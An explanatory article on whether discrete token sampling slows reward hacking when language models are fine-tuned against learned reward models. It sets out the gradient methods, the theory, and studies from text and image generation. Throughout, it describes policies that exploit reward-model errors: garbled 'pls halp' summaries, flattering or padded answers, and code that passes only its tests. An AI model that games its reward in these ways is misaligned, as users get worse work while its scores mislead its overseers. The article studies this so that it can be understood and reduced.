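# Whether discrete token sampling slows reward-model exploitation in language model fine-tuning

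## How a reward model is used to train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give responses that people prefer. Developers collect human judgments about which of two responses is better, train a separate network called the reward model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model's predictions are imperfect, and enough training against it can produce poor text that still scores well. The language model usually learns only from sampled text and its scores, with no gradient passing from the reward model through the text into the language model. Some researchers think that training this way slows the decline in quality.

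RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the current sequence: developers fine-tune a model on example responses, then train it on preferences, and then run more reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

### Tokens and the policy

A language model processes and generates tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. The network takes a prompt and any text generated so far, and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities,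 appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end.

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive draws gives the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

This distribution over responses is the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions. Here the action is the complete response. Any single response has a tiny probability. For example, a response of forty tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about one in a trillion. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so every sequence of tokens, including gibberish, keeps some probability. Training moves probability from some responses to others by changing the network's parameters, θ.

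### The reward model and where it errs

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and their recipe is still the standard one. To build a reward model they took a language model and added a small output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a complete response. They then trained it on pairs of summaries that people had compared. The training assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers response a to response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

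P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the reward model gives two responses the same score, each is equally likely to be preferred. If their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one is preferred about 88% of the time. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons, where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. This pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary.

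Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons. Their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did well on familiar kinds of summaries. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. The model did worse on unusual inputs, scoring a post's title above the same title pasted twice only 58.4% of the time. A smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. Stiennon and colleagues attributed such mistakes to the model's limited capacity and to the small, narrow set of summaries it had learned from.

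More data of the same kind would not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes the problem to distribution shift, which means using a model on data unlike its training data. The initial policy wrote the responses being compared, so training picks the reward-model parameters that best fit human judgment on those responses. No parameters match human judgment on every response, so once the policy changes and writes different responses, other parameters would generally fit better. This would be true even with unlimited comparisons from the initial policy. Collecting comparisons on the new responses would help, but it takes time and money.

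### One round of fine-tuning

The reward model stays fixed while training repeats a short cycle. The software samples one or more responses from the policy for each prompt in a batch. The reward model gives each complete response a single score, without scoring individual tokens. An optimizer then changes θ to make responses with better-than-expected scores more probable and the others less probable. The updated policy generates the responses for the next batch. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this stage.

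Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the initial policy, π₀. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the optimizer maximizes

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over responses sampled from π, the logarithm is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the policy from its starting point. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two policies agree, and at one nat the responses that the new policy writes are, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable as they were at the start. Stiennon and colleagues gave the penalty two jobs: to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and to keep its responses close to those the reward model had seen in training. Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models now leave it out.

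Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of three procedures that recur in the literature. It takes several update steps on each batch, and it stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in the direction indicated by the score. A second network, the value model, predicts the reward from each point in the response, and PPO reinforces a token according to how far the outcome exceeded that prediction.

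Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, keeps PPO's limit on the size of policy changes but drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A response therefore gains probability only if its reward is above the group's mean.

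Best-of-n draws n responses from the policy and returns the one with the highest reward-model score, without training the policy. The distribution of selected responses has a KL divergence from the original policy of log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to compare best-of-n with PPO. Taking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 6 nats, and taking the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

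### When a high score stops meaning a good response

The score that training raises is called the proxy reward. To find out whether the responses have improved, researchers need a better measure, the gold reward, which may come from people, a stronger model or a check against correct answers. Human judgments are expensive at the scale this research needs, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models, and then provided the gold reward for every response the policies produced.

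In their summarization work, Stiennon and colleagues trained a policy very hard against an early reward model. Its summary of a Reddit post about a landlord who would not fix a fridge that had been broken for a month begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends "pls halp". The policy wrote almost the same sentence, misspellings included, for posts about a would-be gymnast, a roommate's rent and a password left saved on a work computer. The summaries kept the gist of each post. The reward model predicted that people would like them, so the proxy reward was high, but people disliked them, so the gold reward was low.

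Exploitation, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward through the reward model's errors rather than through better responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes the feared outcome as a policy that maximizes the proxy reward but does poorly on the ground truth. Exploitation can begin well before that point. A policy's responses may improve while it also gains some reward from the reward model's errors, so that the proxy and gold rewards both rise but the proxy rises faster. Overoptimization is the later stage, in which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

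The policy that wrote about the landlord had moved roughly 250 nats from its starting point. Best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples to move that far, according to the formula above. Heavy training can therefore produce responses that no feasible number of samples from the original policy would include.

### Two routes to a training signal

An optimizer uses the gradient of the average reward, which is how that average changes as the language model's parameters change. If we leave out the prompt and the penalty, this is the gradient of E[r(y)], where y is a response sampled from the language model π. There are two ways to get this gradient, and they require different things of the reward model.

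The first starts from the definition of an average. E[r(y)] is the sum, over all possible responses, of π(y) r(y). The reward of a given response does not depend on θ, so only π(y) needs differentiating. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y), the result is again an average over samples from the policy:

∇ E[r(y)] = E[r(y) ∇ log π(y)]

This is the score-function gradient. The factor ∇ log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more probable, and r(y) scales the step in that direction. The software can estimate the average from a batch of samples. REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm that uses this formula, and PPO and GRPO also build on it. Shang and colleagues call this family, policy gradient methods, the predominant approach to reinforcement learning for language models. The formula uses only the reward's value, not its gradient, so the reward can also come from a person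 or a non-differentiable program. However, the estimate is noisy because it depends heavily on which responses were sampled. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt, from r(y) reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient.

The second route treats the response as a function of the parameters and of some random noise that does not depend on them, y(θ, noise). For a fixed draw of the noise, one can differentiate the reward straight through the response by the chain rule:

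∇ r(y(θ, noise)) = (∂r/∂y) · (∂y/∂θ)

This is the pathwise gradient. Its first factor, the input gradient, is the derivative of the reward model's score with respect to its input, and it shows which small changes to the response would raise the score. The second factor shows how to change the parameters to produce those changes. A reward model for text has an input gradient because it first converts each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, but the second factor poses a problem for text.

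Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, *good*, *fine* and *bad*, with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0. One exact way to sample is to add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and take the token with the largest total. If the random numbers are 0.1, 0.5 and −0.3, the totals are 2.1, 1.5 and −0.3, and the token is *good*. Raising the logit of *fine* by 0.01 increases its total to 1.51, but the token is still *good* and the reward model's score is unchanged, so the derivative of the score with respect to that logit is zero. It stays zero until the logit has risen by 0.6 in total, when the token changes to *fine* and the score jumps, leaving the derivative undefined at that point. The chain rule therefore multiplies the reward model's input gradient by zero almost everywhere, and the policy gets no training signal. The score-function gradient avoids this problem because it differentiates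 the token's probability, which changes smoothly with the logits.

A relaxation gets around the obstacle by replacing the all-or-nothing choice with a mixture. Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, applies one to language-model fine-tuning, the Gumbel-softmax. It keeps the noisy totals and passes them through a softmax in place of picking the largest. With logits ℓ, noise g and a temperature τ, the weight on token i is

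ỹᵢ = exp((ℓᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ℓⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

In the example, τ = 1 gives weights of about 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06. At τ = 0.1 they are 0.998, 0.002 and practically zero, which is almost the same as choosing *good*. The weights change smoothly with the logits, so a gradient can pass through them. The reward model receives the three embeddings blended in these proportions, and so does the policy when it computes the next token, although the blend doesn't correspond to any actual text.

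The straight-through estimator removes the blend from the forward calculation and keeps it in the backward one. Nel writes the token that the networks read as

hard token − stop(ỹ) + ỹ

where the hard token is the ordinary sampled choice and stop( ) returns its argument unchanged but counts as a constant in differentiation. Numerically the two ỹ terms cancel, so the reward model scores real, discrete text. When the software computes derivatives, only the last ỹ responds to the parameters, and the reward model's gradient flows back through it as if the policy had produced the mixture.

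Both methods give an approximate gradient. Nel notes that the Gumbel-softmax gradient is biased with respect to the true discrete objective, and that lowering the temperature reduces the bias but makes the gradient noisier. The reward model must also share the policy's vocabulary, because if it numbers tokens differently, the policy's weight on one token would be applied to another.

Straight-through training gives the policy the reward model's gradient even though the outputs are discrete. The score-function gradient doesn't use the reward model's gradient, and it works just as well on continuous outputs, such as images. Whether outputs are discrete is therefore a separate choice from whether the policy receives the reward model's gradient. Ordinary RLHF on text uses discrete outputs and doesn't give the policy that gradient.

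## The argument that sampling protects the reward model

Ordinary RLHF on text has two features that might make a reward model's errors harder to exploit. The policy learns only from text it has sampled, and it gets no gradient from the reward model. The argument for protection uses both:

1. Manifold premise: sampled token sequences stay near the data manifold, the small part of all possible token sequences that resembles text people or the pretrained model would produce.
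2. Gradient premise: the policy never receives the reward model's input gradient, which is what finds adversarial inputs in other neural networks.
3. Conclusion: exploitation comes later in training, or does less damage.

Either premise could hold without the other.

### How each premise would protect the reward model

The score-function gradient uses only responses that the policy has sampled. Suppose some string of gibberish would earn an enormous reward, but the policy writes it once in a billion responses. A training run that samples a million responses has about one chance in a thousand of producing it, so the reward model's error will probably never affect training. There must be many such strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴⁰ different responses of 200 tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. Because the reward model was trained on comparisons of readable text, its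 scores for meaningless responses are more or less accidental, and some are bound to be high.

This protection comes more from the pretrained model than from discreteness. A policy that picked every token uniformly at random would also have discrete outputs, but almost all of them would be gibberish. The premise is most likely to hold at the start of training, because each update changes what the policy samples next. The policy that wrote "pls halp" about a broken fridge was trained only on sampled text, and it reached that output through a long series of small updates.

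The gradient premise rests on a well-known weakness of neural networks. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a completely different answer, and the classifier's input gradient shows which change to make. The gradient is so useful because an image contains many numbers. Suppose a reward model adds up the 786,432 values in a 512-by-512 color image, using weights of equal size but varying sign. If we nudge each value slightly up or down to match the sign of its weight, every nudge raises the score. If we choose the directions at random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by nearly 900 times less.

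Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as an attack of this kind. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over a series of steps. Its output is continuous, so a reward model's gradient can pass back through the image into the generator. Kim and Sim trained the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in this way against HPSv2, a reward model that predicts human preferences. During training they measured what they call reward sharpness:

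S = E[r(x) − min r(x + ε)], where the minimum is over changes ε smaller than a fixed size

Sharpness is the average drop in score under the most damaging small change to the image. Images scored lower on two other preference models when sharpness was higher, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. Kim and Sim conclude that the generator was optimizing toward narrow peaks in the reward that had little to do with human preference.

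The result fits the gradient premise but doesn't establish it. Both quantities were measured over the course of training, and any quantity that rises during training will correlate negatively with any that falls. The experiment also had no run that used scores alone. Kim and Sim's remedy takes the reward's gradient after shifting the image slightly in the direction that lowers the image's score most, and makes a similar shift in the generator's parameters. This reduced reward hacking even though the generator still received a gradient from the reward model, so the amount of exploitation depends on how training uses the gradient as well as on whether it has one.

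Discreteness might give text some extra protection here. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) notes that the discrete nature of language makes adversarial attacks harder on text than on images and speech. A reward model's input gradient shows how to change a token's embedding to change the score, but usually no token has the resulting embedding. An attacker who knows the gradient still has to find a real token with a similar effect on the score.

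### Who has made the argument, and who disagrees

The clearest published versions of this argument concern image generators. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 against the ImageReward model, comparing a score-function method with ReFL and DRaFT, which both differentiate through the reward model. ReFL reached the highest ImageReward score on prompts like those used in training, 1.29 against 0.85 for the score-function method, but human raters preferred the score-function method's images to those from ReFL or DRaFT. Zhang and colleagues hypothesized that ReFL and DRaFT hack the reward more readily because they can use the reward model's gradients directly. They did not test this by changing gradient access alone, and the methods also differ in other ways.

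Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, state the argument most exactly. They train a "student" image generator to match, in a few denoising steps, what a slower "teacher" produces in many. Fixed networks called encoders convert both images to vectors, and the reward is the similarity of the vectors. Because the encoders are differentiable, Tighkhorshid and colleagues could have trained the student directly on the reward's gradient, which is called pathwise training. They used PPO instead, partly because they expected less exploitation. They argue that pathwise training moves each sample precisely along the encoder's input gradient, even where this raises the reward without improving the image. PPO never evaluates that gradient. Its updates follow the gradient only on average, smoothed by the policy's random noise, and each update is clipped.

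They add that policy optimization is "not immune", and other parts of their paper show why. If both methods use the same random sampling process, they estimate the same gradient in expectation, with different amounts of noise, so with enough samples PPO would push the student toward the same exploits. Tighkhorshid and colleagues call reward hacking the central limitation of their method. The reward kept rising after image quality had leveled off, so they used a separate measure of quality to decide when to stop training. Their measurements mostly favor PPO over direct backpropagation, though the two sets of runs differed in more than gradient access.

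This account has to be modified for text. An image generator's random noise shifts pixel values by small amounts, so averaging over many samples recovers a blurred version of the input gradient. A language model's randomness replaces one whole token with another, so the expected training signal depends only on the scores of real token sequences, not on the reward model's slope between them. In this respect the gradient premise is stronger for text than for images. But the policy can still learn to produce a real sequence that the reward model scores too highly.

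Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) mention the 2024 hypothesis in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* and report that reinforcement learning from scores exploited every reward they tried. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro on each of four rewards: a preference model, an object detector, those two combined, and a model that checks images against prompts. In each case the images included distorted objects, duplicated limbs or merged bodies that the reward did not penalize. The same training also brought some real improvement, raising Janus-Pro's realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48.

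In online discussion of Stiennon and colleagues' results in 2020, practitioners who had found reinforcement learning unstable urged training the policy by gradient ascent directly on the reward model. They were concerned about efficiency, because the gradient of a differentiable reward model can provide information about how to improve a response, and score-based training reduces that information to one number.

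A 2026 debate concerned the safety of models that would reason in vectors instead of words, so that gradients could pass through the whole chain of reasoning. Supporters said developers could then train on known good answers without a reward model, which would leave nothing to exploit. Critics replied that policy gradients can optimize the same objective, so any difference in safety must come from which solutions each optimizer tends to find. Neither side had experiments to settle the question.

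The critics' reply also applies to the argument for sampling. A sampled method and a gradient method that maximize the same proxy reward have the same best policy, including any exploitation of the reward model's errors. If sampling protects the reward model, it must do so by changing the path training takes or where it stops.

### Separating discreteness from gradient access

A method can have discrete or continuous outputs, and it can use the reward model's gradient or only its scores. Methods exist for all four combinations.

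| | Reward model's gradient reaches the policy | Policy learns from scores only |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous outputs** | DRaFT and ReFL on diffusion models | DDPO on diffusion models |
| **Discrete outputs** | GRADE with the straight-through estimator, on text | REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO on text |

DRaFT sends the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps. DDPO treats each denoising step as an action and reinforces the steps that led to high-scoring images, much as PPO reinforces tokens. GRADE is the relaxation method that Nel applied to language models.

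DRaFT and DDPO both produce continuous outputs, but only DRaFT uses the reward model's gradient. If DRaFT exploits its reward model sooner, that supports the gradient premise but is not evidence about discreteness. Comparing GRADE with PPO tests the effect of gradient access on text, which is more relevant to language models. Comparing DRaFT on images with PPO on text would change gradient access, discreteness, the kind of output and the reward model, so it could not show which of them mattered.

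The effect of discreteness is harder to isolate. Janus-Pro provides some evidence because it generates images from discrete tokens, much as a language model generates sentences. Hong and colleagues trained it using only reward scores, as in ordinary RLHF, and it still exploited its rewards. Discrete sampling therefore doesn't fully prevent exploitation, but this result doesn't show whether a continuous generator would have exploited the same rewards sooner.

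Some methods train without the reward model's gradient but use an approximation to it during generation. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) used PPO with a value model that predicts the final reward from a half-finished, noisy image. After training, they used the value model's input gradient to steer the generator toward higher predicted reward. This gradient would be available even if the original reward were a non-differentiable program, because the value model is a learned, differentiable approximation to it. Whether the reward gradient is withheld therefore depends on the whole training and generation procedure, and developers can undo the withholding by training a differentiable copy of the reward model.

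### What "slower" could mean

The simplest reading of the argument is that sampling slows exploitation per training step, but the compute per step varies between methods, so a method can converge in fewer steps and still use more compute. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the score-function method converged in about 1,000 steps and DRaFT in about 4,000, but on the same number of GPUs the score-function method took 12.1 hours and DRaFT took 8.4.

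Policies can also be compared at the same KL divergence from their starting point, since the same number of training steps can move two policies very different distances. Nel trained each method for 250 steps. The straight-through version ended at a KL divergence of roughly 10 to 12, while REINFORCE stayed near zero. A policy that has barely moved has had little opportunity to exploit the reward model, so its good behavior is weak evidence about the method. KL divergence is an imperfect measure of that opportunity, though, because harmless changes of wording can also increase it.

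For someone who wants better responses, the useful measure is exploitation per unit of genuine improvement. Suppose that after 100 steps, method A has raised the proxy reward by 3 points, 2 from better responses and 1 from the reward model's errors. Method B has raised it by 1.5 points, 1 from better responses and 0.5 from errors. If B continues at the same rate, it will match A's gains at step 200, with the same 1 point from errors. B therefore slows improvement and exploitation equally and doesn't protect the reward model. A protective method would gain the same 2 points from better responses with less than 1 point from errors.

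Liang and colleagues observed something close to method B when they added a KL penalty to their image training. The penalty slowed reward growth, but when they compared runs with and without it at similar reward values, the images showed qualitatively similar hacking. They concluded that the penalty mainly changes the timescale of optimization. They judged the similarity by looking at the images, which is weaker evidence than a measurement against a gold reward. Comparing at similar reward values was still the right choice, because less hacking after a fixed number of steps could reflect either protection or slower learning.

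The last measure is how high the gold reward gets before it starts to fall, and how low it goes if training continues. A method could delay the fall without raising the peak. Liang and colleagues found that training on two rewards together made hacking milder and delayed it, but shortcuts could still take over with long enough training, so they recommended stopping early. The height of the peak matters more than the number of steps taken to reach it if a developer checks quality often and stops at the peak. A delay is still useful to a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps without checking, even if the peak is no higher.

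### Exploits that look ordinary and exploits that do not

An off-manifold exploit is an overrated output that does not resemble ordinary text or images. Zhang and colleagues show examples from DRaFT and ReFL, whose images filled with excessive detail and high-frequency noise. The equivalent for a language model would be a string of unrelated tokens that receives a high reward.

An on-manifold exploit looks ordinary but scores higher than it deserves. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' smaller reward model favored the ending "What should I do?", which is a normal sentence. Such exploits also occur in image generation. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, training on a reward that checks for the right objects often produced those objects with a simplified or missing background. Hong and colleagues' preference reward led to bright, oversaturated pictures.

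The manifold premise offers no protection against on-manifold exploits, because the policy already samples them. Suppose GRPO samples eight summaries of a post, and the one ending in "What should I do?" scores above the group's mean because of that sentence. The update makes the whole summary more probable, including its last sentence, so later groups will contain more summaries that end this way, and after a modest number of updates most of them might. The policy can learn this without an input gradient, as long as the reward model makes the same mistake fairly often.

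Such mistakes can be very common. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible structural fault. Their preference reward scored the better image higher in 108 pairs, barely more than half. Training on that reward does little to discourage the faults, and the generator will learn to produce more of them if they happen to accompany something the reward favors. The gradient premise applies mainly to a different kind of error, the narrow spikes that random sampling would rarely hit. Access to the gradient might also speed up the learning of on-manifold exploits, but a generator can still learn them without it.

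If both premises are true, sampling should change the kind of exploitation more than the amount. Gibberish should become rarer, while plausible responses that the reward model overrates should remain common. Sampling would then offer the most protection against the exploits that are easiest to detect, since people notice gibberish at a glance and the pretrained model gives it a very low probability. A fluent response that is slightly too long or too agreeable passes both checks.

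Some cases fall between the two kinds. A human body merged with a bear's head would not appear in a real photograph, but image generators make mistakes of that sort without any reward training, so a pretrained model might produce it. The "pls halp" summaries are readable and use misspellings that people type, but the original policy would almost never have written them.

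## What theory predicts about the speed of exploitation

How soon training finds an exploit depends on how often the policy samples it and on what each sample reveals about higher-scoring alternatives. Both can be calculated exactly for simplified policies.

### Continuous outputs: the same average, different noise

Suppose a policy draws a number y from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and the reward is −(y − 3)². Training adjusts μ, which starts at 0. The average reward is −(μ − 3)² − 1, so its gradient at the start is 6.

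The pathwise method estimates this gradient from the slope of the reward at the sampled output, 6 − 2y. These estimates average 6, with a standard deviation of 2. The score-function method multiplies the reward by ∇ log π(y), which here equals y. Its estimates also average 6, but their standard deviation is about 15, or about 9 after subtracting the average reward as a baseline. Even with the baseline, the score-function method needs about 20 samples to match the precision of one pathwise estimate.

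The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) shows that the score-function and pathwise gradient estimates have the same average for continuous outputs generally, as long as the reward is differentiable. The difference in their noise tends to grow as outputs get larger. When the reward is a sum over D parts of the output, the variance of the score-function estimate can grow as D², while the variance of the pathwise estimate has a bound that depends on how steep the reward is and does not rise with D. But the pathwise estimate can be noisier when the reward is very jagged.

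Jaggedness matters here because narrow errors in a reward model are steep. Adding a ripple of 0.1 cos(50y) to the reward above changes no score by more than 0.1, but the ripple's slope reaches 5, which doubles the noise in the pathwise estimate. The average gradient stays at 6 under both methods because the policy's outputs spread over many cycles of the ripple and the slopes cancel. If the policy's standard deviation were 0.01, averaging would leave about 88% of the ripple's amplitude, and either method could get stuck on a crest.

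With continuous outputs, then, the policy's randomness protects it from narrow errors in the reward model, and access to the gradient mainly reduces the number of samples training needs. Pathwise training of image generators often has less of this randomness. Tighkhorshid and colleagues describe direct backpropagation as following the local derivative of a single deterministic trajectory. Comparing it with a noisy score-function method therefore doesn't isolate the effect of gradient access, because the amount of randomness differs too.

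### Why the equality fails for tokens

For a single token, the average reward is Σ pᵢrᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of token i and rᵢ is the reward for choosing it. Computing the exact gradient requires the reward of every token in the vocabulary, which *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) notes is impractical when the reward comes from a neural network. The score-function method scores only the tokens it samples, and its gradient estimate is correct on average.

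The exact gradient depends on differences in reward between pairs of tokens, rᵢ − rⱼ. As Wang and Bui explain, the straight-through estimator replaces each difference with a linear approximation, the slope of the reward at the sampled token j multiplied by the step from j to i. This approximation is exact only if the reward changes linearly between tokens, which is not guaranteed for a neural reward model.

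Straight-through training can settle on the wrong policy even with only two tokens. In one example, the policy chooses z = 0 or z = 1 and earns a reward of −(z − 0.49)². Token 0 earns −0.2401 and token 1 earns −0.2601, so the best policy always chooses 0. The slope of the reward points toward 1 at token 0 and toward 0 at token 1. These slopes average to zero when the policy chooses 1 with probability 0.49, and straight-through training settles there. A blend of the tokens at z = 0.49 would earn a reward of zero, but the policy can never output it. *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* (2024) reports that Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimators both fail on problems of this form. The score-function method finds the best policy, but slowly, because the two rewards differ by only 0.02.

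The Gumbel-softmax bias that Nel noted has the same source. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) points out that the gradient is unbiased for a relaxed objective that allows blends. A relaxation can therefore lead the policy toward errors in how the reward model scores blends, and score-based training never encounters those errors. More accurate approximations are noisier. ReinMax, for example, uses the slopes at both tokens. Wang and Bui tested it on a small model with discrete internal variables and found that its estimates had a standard deviation of 7.4, against 2.7 for straight-through.

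*REBAR* (2017) also uses the reward's gradient, but without this bias. It starts from the score-function estimate and uses a relaxation only to cancel some of that estimate's noise, so the average update is the same as in REINFORCE. A policy trained this way would favor the same exploits, on average, as one trained from scores alone, even though its training uses the reward model's input gradient. It is unclear whether the extra information justifies the extra computation. REBAR needs three forward and two backward passes per sample, and in the 2024 paper's informal count, five studies favored methods that use only rewards and three favored REBAR or a close relative.

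### One score or ten million derivatives

For a response of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, one backward pass through the reward model gives a derivative for every vocabulary item at every position, or ten million numbers. Each estimates how the score would change if that token appeared in that position. Score-based training uses a single score for the whole response, which doesn't show how much each token contributed and gives no direct information about tokens the policy did not sample.

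This is the strongest argument that withholding the gradient slows exploitation. If a single unusual token would raise the score, the derivatives can identify it immediately, while a score-based learner has to sample it first. But the derivatives are only linear estimates, so many of the ten million will be wrong. Programs that attack language models therefore use the derivatives to choose a few promising substitutions, then score the actual sequences.

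A policy in training also has to change a token's logit to make that token more likely, and the softmax function makes this slow for improbable tokens.

### Why common exploits spread first

Treat each complete response as a single choice with its own logit ℓᵢ. Raising ℓᵢ increases pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and decreases each other probability pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. The average reward r̄ = Σ pⱼrⱼ therefore changes at the rate

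∂r̄/∂ℓᵢ = pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to this quantity. A response gains only if its reward is above average, and the size of the gain depends on how probable the response already is. Suppose a policy has three possible responses:

| Response | Probability | Reward | Update to its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.949999 | 0 | −0.0475 |
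| Long, flattering answer | 0.05 | 1 | +0.0475 |
| Rare exploit | 0.000001 | 10 | +0.00001 |

The rare exploit earns ten times the reward of the flattering answer, but its update is nearly 4,800 times smaller. These updates are exact gradients, calculated over every possible response, so sampling does not cause the rare exploit's slow start.

Shang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare training on a proxy reward with training on the true reward, where the two rewards differ only on outputs that the initial policy rarely produces. For any chosen length of training, the two trained policies stay close if those outputs are improbable enough, even when training uses exact gradients. However, the maximum probability for which the guarantee holds shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

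Sampling makes the early updates less regular. With 512 samples a step, the flattering answer appears about 26 times per step. The rare exploit first appears after about 2,000 steps on average, and a 250-step run has a 12% chance of including it. Until it appears, it gets no direct reinforcement. When it appears, that one sample produces a large update because its reward is far above the rest of the batch.

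A common exploit can delay a rarer and worse one. In this example, by the time the flattering answer makes up 99% of responses, the rare exploit's probability has fallen by about half, so the expected wait to sample it is about twice as long.

The factor pᵢ remains even when the policy receives the reward model's gradient. In the plain straight-through estimator at a temperature of 1, the update to a token's logit is pᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ), where gᵢ is the reward model's derivative for that token and ḡ is the average derivative. The update for a token with a probability of one in a million is therefore scaled down by a factor of a million. The gradient still has an advantage because this factor applies to individual tokens. A whole response may be extremely improbable even though each of its tokens is fairly likely at its position, and the derivatives can reinforce all of those tokens even if the policy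 has never sampled them together.

### How partial successes bring rare exploits forward

Real responses share the network's parameters, so their logits are not independent, and reinforcing one response also changes the probability of others. In the model that Shang and colleagues analyze, each response has a feature vector, and its logit changes with its own reward and with the rewards of other responses that have similar features. The second effect can be large for a rare response, because the updates come from common responses.

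Suppose an exploit needs three independent habits, each present in 1% of responses. The full combination has a probability of one in a million, as before. If the reward model gives no extra reward for having only one or two of the habits, the combination still takes about 2,000 steps to appear. But each habit appears in about five of the 512 samples in the first step, so if each raises the score a little by itself, training can reinforce all three separately. Once each is present in half of the responses, the full combination appears in an eighth of them, or 64 samples per step. The policy that wrote the "pls halp" summaries probably learned to write them this way, since clipped wording and misspellings can each become more common gradually.

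Correct answers can also bring an exploit forward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training in which a program accepts every correct response and also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct, hacked and rejected responses. With exact gradients, q grows when

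(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative and grows with q, so hacking can reinforce itself. When hacks are rare, this term is close to zero, and the first term determines whether hacking increases. That term is positive when the changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favor hacks over correct responses. For example, a policy that learns to write code that passes tests might also learn to write code that works only for those tests.

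If there is only one response of each kind and each has its own logit, the condition reduces to q > ½. Hacks and correct answers earn the same reward, and whichever is already more common becomes more common relative to the other. A rare hack would then become rarer relative to correct answers unless it shared features with the responses that training reinforces.

### Where an ideal optimizer ends

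How long an exploit takes to appear is a separate question from how much of it the finished policy contains. When training includes a KL penalty, the best possible policy has a simple formula. The objective is to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)]

with the probabilities summing to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero yields

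r(y) − β (log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that enforces the sum. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The ideal policy, π*, multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential function of its reward. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that every other policy falls short of π* by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*.

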